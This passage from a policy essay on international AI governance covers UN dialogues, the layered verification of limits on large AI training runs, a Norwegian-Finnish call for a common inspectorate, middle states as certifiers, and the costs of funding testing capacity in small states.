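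Participation has widened since. In February 2026, 86 countries, including the United States and China, signed a non-binding statement on trustworthy AI in New Delhi, according to The Brussels Times' *Dozens of countries, including Belgium, sign 'safe, trustworthy and robust' AI statement*. The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance followed in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Its co-chairs counted delegations from 163 countries, more than 3,000 participants and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The EU's diplomatic service gave higher figures, more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants, in *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*. Even on the lower count, at most 30 UN members were absent, so at least 88 of the group of 118 attended.

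The two co-chairs of the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance came from El Salvador and Estonia, which both have fewer than ten million people. Their non-binding, 18-page summary records where delegates seemed to agree. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, one point of agreement was that differences in skills, computing power and institutional capacity decide which countries can develop and govern AI. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that universal membership gives any such forum legitimacy but makes agreement on substance harder.

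Delegates differed on basic matters. Three legal scholars found in EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) that the EU, Australia and Uruguay based their statements on international human rights law, while the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries, did not mention human rights. The scholars think commitments are most likely on access to AI together with the ability to govern it. In written submissions before the meeting, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, and most other groups put safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026).

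Testing capacity matters more in technical committees, where rule-writing is less visible. A committee usually works from a draft, and a state that has already run tests can supply one. In March 2025 the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, adopted a standard for benchmarking the large models that other AI products run on. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the standard's backers are now turning it into a shared testing system, and that the state-backed China Academy of Information and Communications Technology leads the work. A health ministry without its own tests may well adopt such a system, along with its developers' idea of a good answer, whether those developers are Chinese or American.

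The African Union's AI strategy gives some idea of what absent states might add. Okolo and Raji describe how it has one risk category for environmental damage, including electronic waste and data centres' strain on water supplies, and another for the erosion of African knowledge and cultural identity. The EU's Act mainly sorts AI systems by how dangerous their use is, so a law that copies it will probably cover both subjects less fully.

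But the strategy also weakens the claim that influence depends mainly on testers, because African governments wrote it when the continent had no AI safety institute. Similarly, Tran credits India with using its 2023 G20 presidency to move the discussion of AI towards development and inclusion, two years before the Indian government announced an institute. A state can influence principles through diplomacy alone. It probably needs testers to influence a benchmark, though nobody has separated the effect of testers from the effects of wealth and membership of influential international groups.

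Large states also lose when other states are absent, though less than the absent states do. An American test that ignores caste mostly fails people in India, but Seattle banned caste discrimination in 2023 and could use the test that Indian researchers built. Native speakers could also help developers find the languages in which their models' safeguards are weakest, which matters to large states because anyone there can type in those languages.

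### How states might verify limits on AI development

Governments have signed no agreement that limits the development of powerful AI. If they did, each would want to check that the others were complying. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed plan for doing so, based on interviews with 18 experts and a review of earlier proposals. The plan covers only work that uses thousands of high-end AI chips for several months, which leaves out universities and ordinary businesses.

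Suppose the agreement requires companies to test all very large models for their usefulness in making weapons before releasing them. Inspectors would have to confirm that the company trained the model as it declared, that the test results belong to that model, that no known data centre did undeclared work, and that nobody has a hidden data centre. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of evidence, each of which could in principle cover all four points.

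| Layer | How it would work | What a state needs in order to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record traces of their work for confidential analysis | Chip experts who can tell whether a chip matches its published design |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have examined copy the data passing between chips and compare them with the declared work | Hardware and software experts, and access to the data centre |
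| Sensors | Power meters and similar devices estimate how much the chips did, and inspectors rerun samples of the declared work | Sensors, a small secure computer cluster and access to the data centre |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations in confidence | A safe channel and protection that foreign employees trust |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees and look for contradictions | Trained interviewers and a legal right to question people |
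| National intelligence | Agencies use human sources, intercepted signals and computer operations | An intelligence service with a long reach |

The sensor layer works like an accountant's check. A data centre with 10,000 chips that runs for 90 days has

10,000 × 24 × 90 = 21.6 million chip-hours

available. Suppose the company declares one training run of 15 million chip-hours. Inspectors repeat random pieces of that run on their own secure machines to see whether the results match. If the power meters suggest that the chips were busy for 20 million hours, the company has to explain the other 5 million. They might have gone on answering customers' questions or on training a second, secret model.

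A hidden data centre has no declaration to check, so it has to be found first. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 10,000 chips draw about 14 megawatts, more than 10,000 American homes use. A government would notice that load on its own grid. Finding such a data centre in another country is mostly work for intelligence agencies, supplemented by satellite pictures.

The layers should reinforce one another. If each had a 30 percent chance of catching a given violation, and they failed independently, the chance that at least one would succeed is

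1 − 0.7⁶ ≈ 0.88.

A small state acting alone could hope to use whistleblowers and perhaps interviews. If each independently had a 30% chance of detecting a violation, together they would have a 51% chance (1 − 0.7² = 0.51). That estimate is generous, because loyal employees would defeat both methods at once, and an engineer in California or Shenzhen has little reason to call an office on a distant island.

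Much of the plan also has yet to be built. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the chip, tap and sensor layers until researchers solve a long list of technical problems. The personnel layers could start sooner, but it is unclear how well they would work.

### Why a small signatory needs a common inspectorate

A small state has to rely on others to learn what happens inside a foreign data centre. Members of the nuclear test-ban organisation can judge raw seismic recordings for themselves, but a secret AI training run produces no seismic signal. The small state could trust an ally's intelligence service, but the ally may have reasons to exaggerate or withhold information. A common inspectorate would let the small state appoint some of the staff, read the same findings as the large members and vote on how to respond.

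A small island state could benefit from rivalry between large states without paying for inspections itself. If the United States and China inspected each other's data centres, each would have good reason to look closely, and the island would be safer. But the two rivals might agree to overlook something they both wanted to do, and they could keep their findings secret. Baker and colleagues warn that a verification system could centralise information and power, and suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action. Small states could be among those parties.

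Large states have a reason to want small ones in such an agreement, because a company could otherwise put its chips in a country where officials lack the expertise to check on them. The United States already addresses this concern bluntly, by restricting sales of high-end chips to more than a dozen countries. Baker and colleagues suggest that if inspectors could verify how buyers use exported chips, the United States might replace blanket bans with narrower rules, and its companies could sell more. In that case, a rich state that paid for checks abroad would gain money as well as safety.

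But this effect looks small for now. The United States and China hold most of the computing power in the largest known clusters, so an agreement between them would cover most of the danger, even without a hundred small states. Such an agreement depends mainly on whether the two governments want one. On 20 September 2026, senior officials from both pledged further talks on AI safety, according to The Straits Times. A small state's capacity would matter more once large clusters spread to other countries.

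### The Norwegian-Finnish call

The next day Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), an appeal published on the Finnish president's website that deals with both inspection and the capacity gap. The first 22 signatories lead 20 countries and the European Commission. Ten of the countries, including Estonia, Iceland, Moldova and Singapore, have fewer than ten million people, but none is a Caribbean or Pacific island state.

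The leaders want companies to test models before release and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure that countries in every region have access to expertise and "trusted evaluation". They also ask UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds. *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (Anews, 2026) reports that Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, explained his support by saying that AI's risks cross borders.

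The appeal for global oversight creates no agency, sets no thresholds and binds nobody, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Britain and France were not among its first signatories, though in November they signed the narrower Paris declaration on sharing test results. The United States and China, the two countries an inspectorate would mostly have to inspect, have joined neither.

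Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch, objects that negotiating a global agreement would take years while the companies carried on. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he says the EU and the American government could act now by enforcing existing European law and laws against computer break-ins, with prison terms or fines in the billions for those responsible. That would probably change companies' behaviour faster than a new institution could. But a small state would then depend on decisions in Brussels and Washington, where prosecutors have no duty to protect its residents. Prosecutions could go ahead while states negotiate over an institution.

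### Blocs and the cost of repeated checks

Fragmentation means different groups of states require different tests and documents and do not accept each other's results. According to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), many countries already have to choose between closed American systems and open-weight Chinese ones. Separate rules for each bloc would make that choice harder to reverse.

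If each country required its own check, small companies would be affected first. Suppose a Kenyan firm sells a crop-disease tool in ten countries, and each requires a separate check costing $40,000, for a total of $400,000. If all ten accepted one full check and the other nine countries each added a $7,000 local test, the total would be $103,000. A global vendor could afford either amount, but the Kenyan firm might survive only the second.

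Costa Rica, with about five million people, proposed at the Geneva meeting that states reach a "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. Chatham House says this could include common terms, comparable categories of risk, consistent documents, compatible incident reports and test methods that work in several languages. Governments can take these technical steps without settling their political disputes. Chatham House adds that the UN process cannot bind the United States or China.

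Unequal capacity probably does not cause the fragmentation of global AI rules. Weak states often copy a stronger state's law, which makes rules more uniform on paper. The deepest divisions are between the United States, the European Union and China, which have the most capacity. Small states with more staff could help these powers understand each other's rules but could not make them agree.

### Middle-sized states as certifiers

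Tran argues that division between the great powers creates an opening for "technological swing states", which have technical skill and ties to both sides. Even with full access to a large model, regulators may not be able to tell why it gives a particular answer, so they turn to audits, certificates and records of how a company works, much as medicines regulators approve drugs without fully understanding how they act. Tran reasons that because the United States and China cannot credibly check each other, a state that both trust could issue the certificates and gain influence over the rules.

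Tran's cases are South Korea, Singapore and India, and Chatham House makes a related argument for Britain. Some of these cases support the idea of a certifier better than others.

| State | Main source of influence | Evidence that it could certify | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Memory chips that both powers need | Little, since its bargaining has been over trade | Depends on American permission and Chinese customers |
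| Singapore | Data centres, cables and respected rules | Free test software and joint tests in ten languages | No power to make a developer open a closed model |
| India | Diplomacy in several blocs and a huge market | Little so far | Its safety institute is not yet fully in place |
| Britain | Some of the best public testers | Regular tests of frontier models | Close ties to the United States, and access that developers can refuse |

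South Korea's influence comes from the chips it makes. Tran cites a projection that it would produce more than 60 percent of the world's memory chips in 2025, and more than half of its chip exports went to China in 2024. Despite its export controls, the United States let Korean companies keep supplying American equipment to their factories in China, but in mid-2025 it signalled that it might withdraw the permission. South Korea used its position to win time for its companies but did not certify anything for either side.

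Singapore is the strongest case because it has working tools and experienced testers, and much of Southeast Asia's data passes through its networks. Tran says Singapore already connects OECD principles, ISO standards and regional data rules. However, none of the cases, including Singapore's, includes an American or Chinese authority that relied on a third country's certificate for an AI model. Tran calls the study an initial exploration and does not claim to establish what causes influence.

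A dispute over a frontier model would be the hardest test for a certifier such as Singapore. It would need the developer's consent to examine the model, as Britain does. It would also need the United States and China to accept an unwelcome verdict, and either could threaten its trade. An inspectorate with many members could spread that pressure among them.

A middle-sized state could more plausibly take on a modest role, checking AI tools for its neighbours, which requires no great power's approval. Singapore, for example, could check hospital tools and chatbots for neighbours such as Laos, whose officials would then add a short local test. The neighbours would be relying on Singapore's judgment, so they should ask who pays for its tests.

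### What would show that large states gain from paying

By a rough calculation, large states could fund the four-person unit described earlier, at $269,000 a year, in each of the 118 countries outside the seven initiatives for about $32 million a year. That is less than half of what Britain allocated to AI safety in 2025. If a serious cross-border incident would cost large states $1 billion, the programme would pay for itself by lowering the yearly chance of one by 3.2 percentage points. Units this small could not test frontier models in depth, so any reduction would have to come mostly from earlier warnings and better checks of products in use.

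Even if the programme brought a good return overall, no single government might be willing to fund it alone. If five large states each gained $10 million a year, they would gain $50 million together, but none would spend the full $32 million. They would need to agree on shares, as the test-ban organisation's members do. Governments could also charge developers, since the agents in the 2026 incidents belonged to companies. If companies released 20 frontier models a year, a fee of $1.6 million on each would cover the cost. The United States, which opposes central authority over AI, would probably resist any international body that tried to collect the fee.

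Better evidence on early warning would be cheap to collect. Organisers could send a fictional incident notice to the official contacts of 60 countries, half of which had testers or a response team, and record how long each took to confirm the details and warn others. They could also trace real incidents that harmed people in large states and record whether the system or its operator had been in a country without checks. Large states would have a strong reason to pay for checks in such countries if this were true of one incident in three, but if it were true of only one in fifty, the spending would have to be justified as aid.

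Researchers could look for havens by collecting products that a European regulator had restricted and pairing countries with similar incomes, languages and market sizes but different enforcement. If weak enforcement does not attract these products, the country with weaker enforcement in each pair should receive the product first about half the time. A study of about 195 products would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 60 percent.

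Verification methods need a practical trial. A government and a cooperative company could hide an undeclared training job in one of ten data centres and ask several teams to find it. One team would use only interviews, another would use interviews and power meters, and a third would draw its inspectors from both large and small states. Repeated trials would show which methods work and whether a mixed inspectorate finds violations as reliably as a great power's own experts. If it does, large states could accept the mixed inspectorate's findings about each other, and would have their own reason to help fund it.
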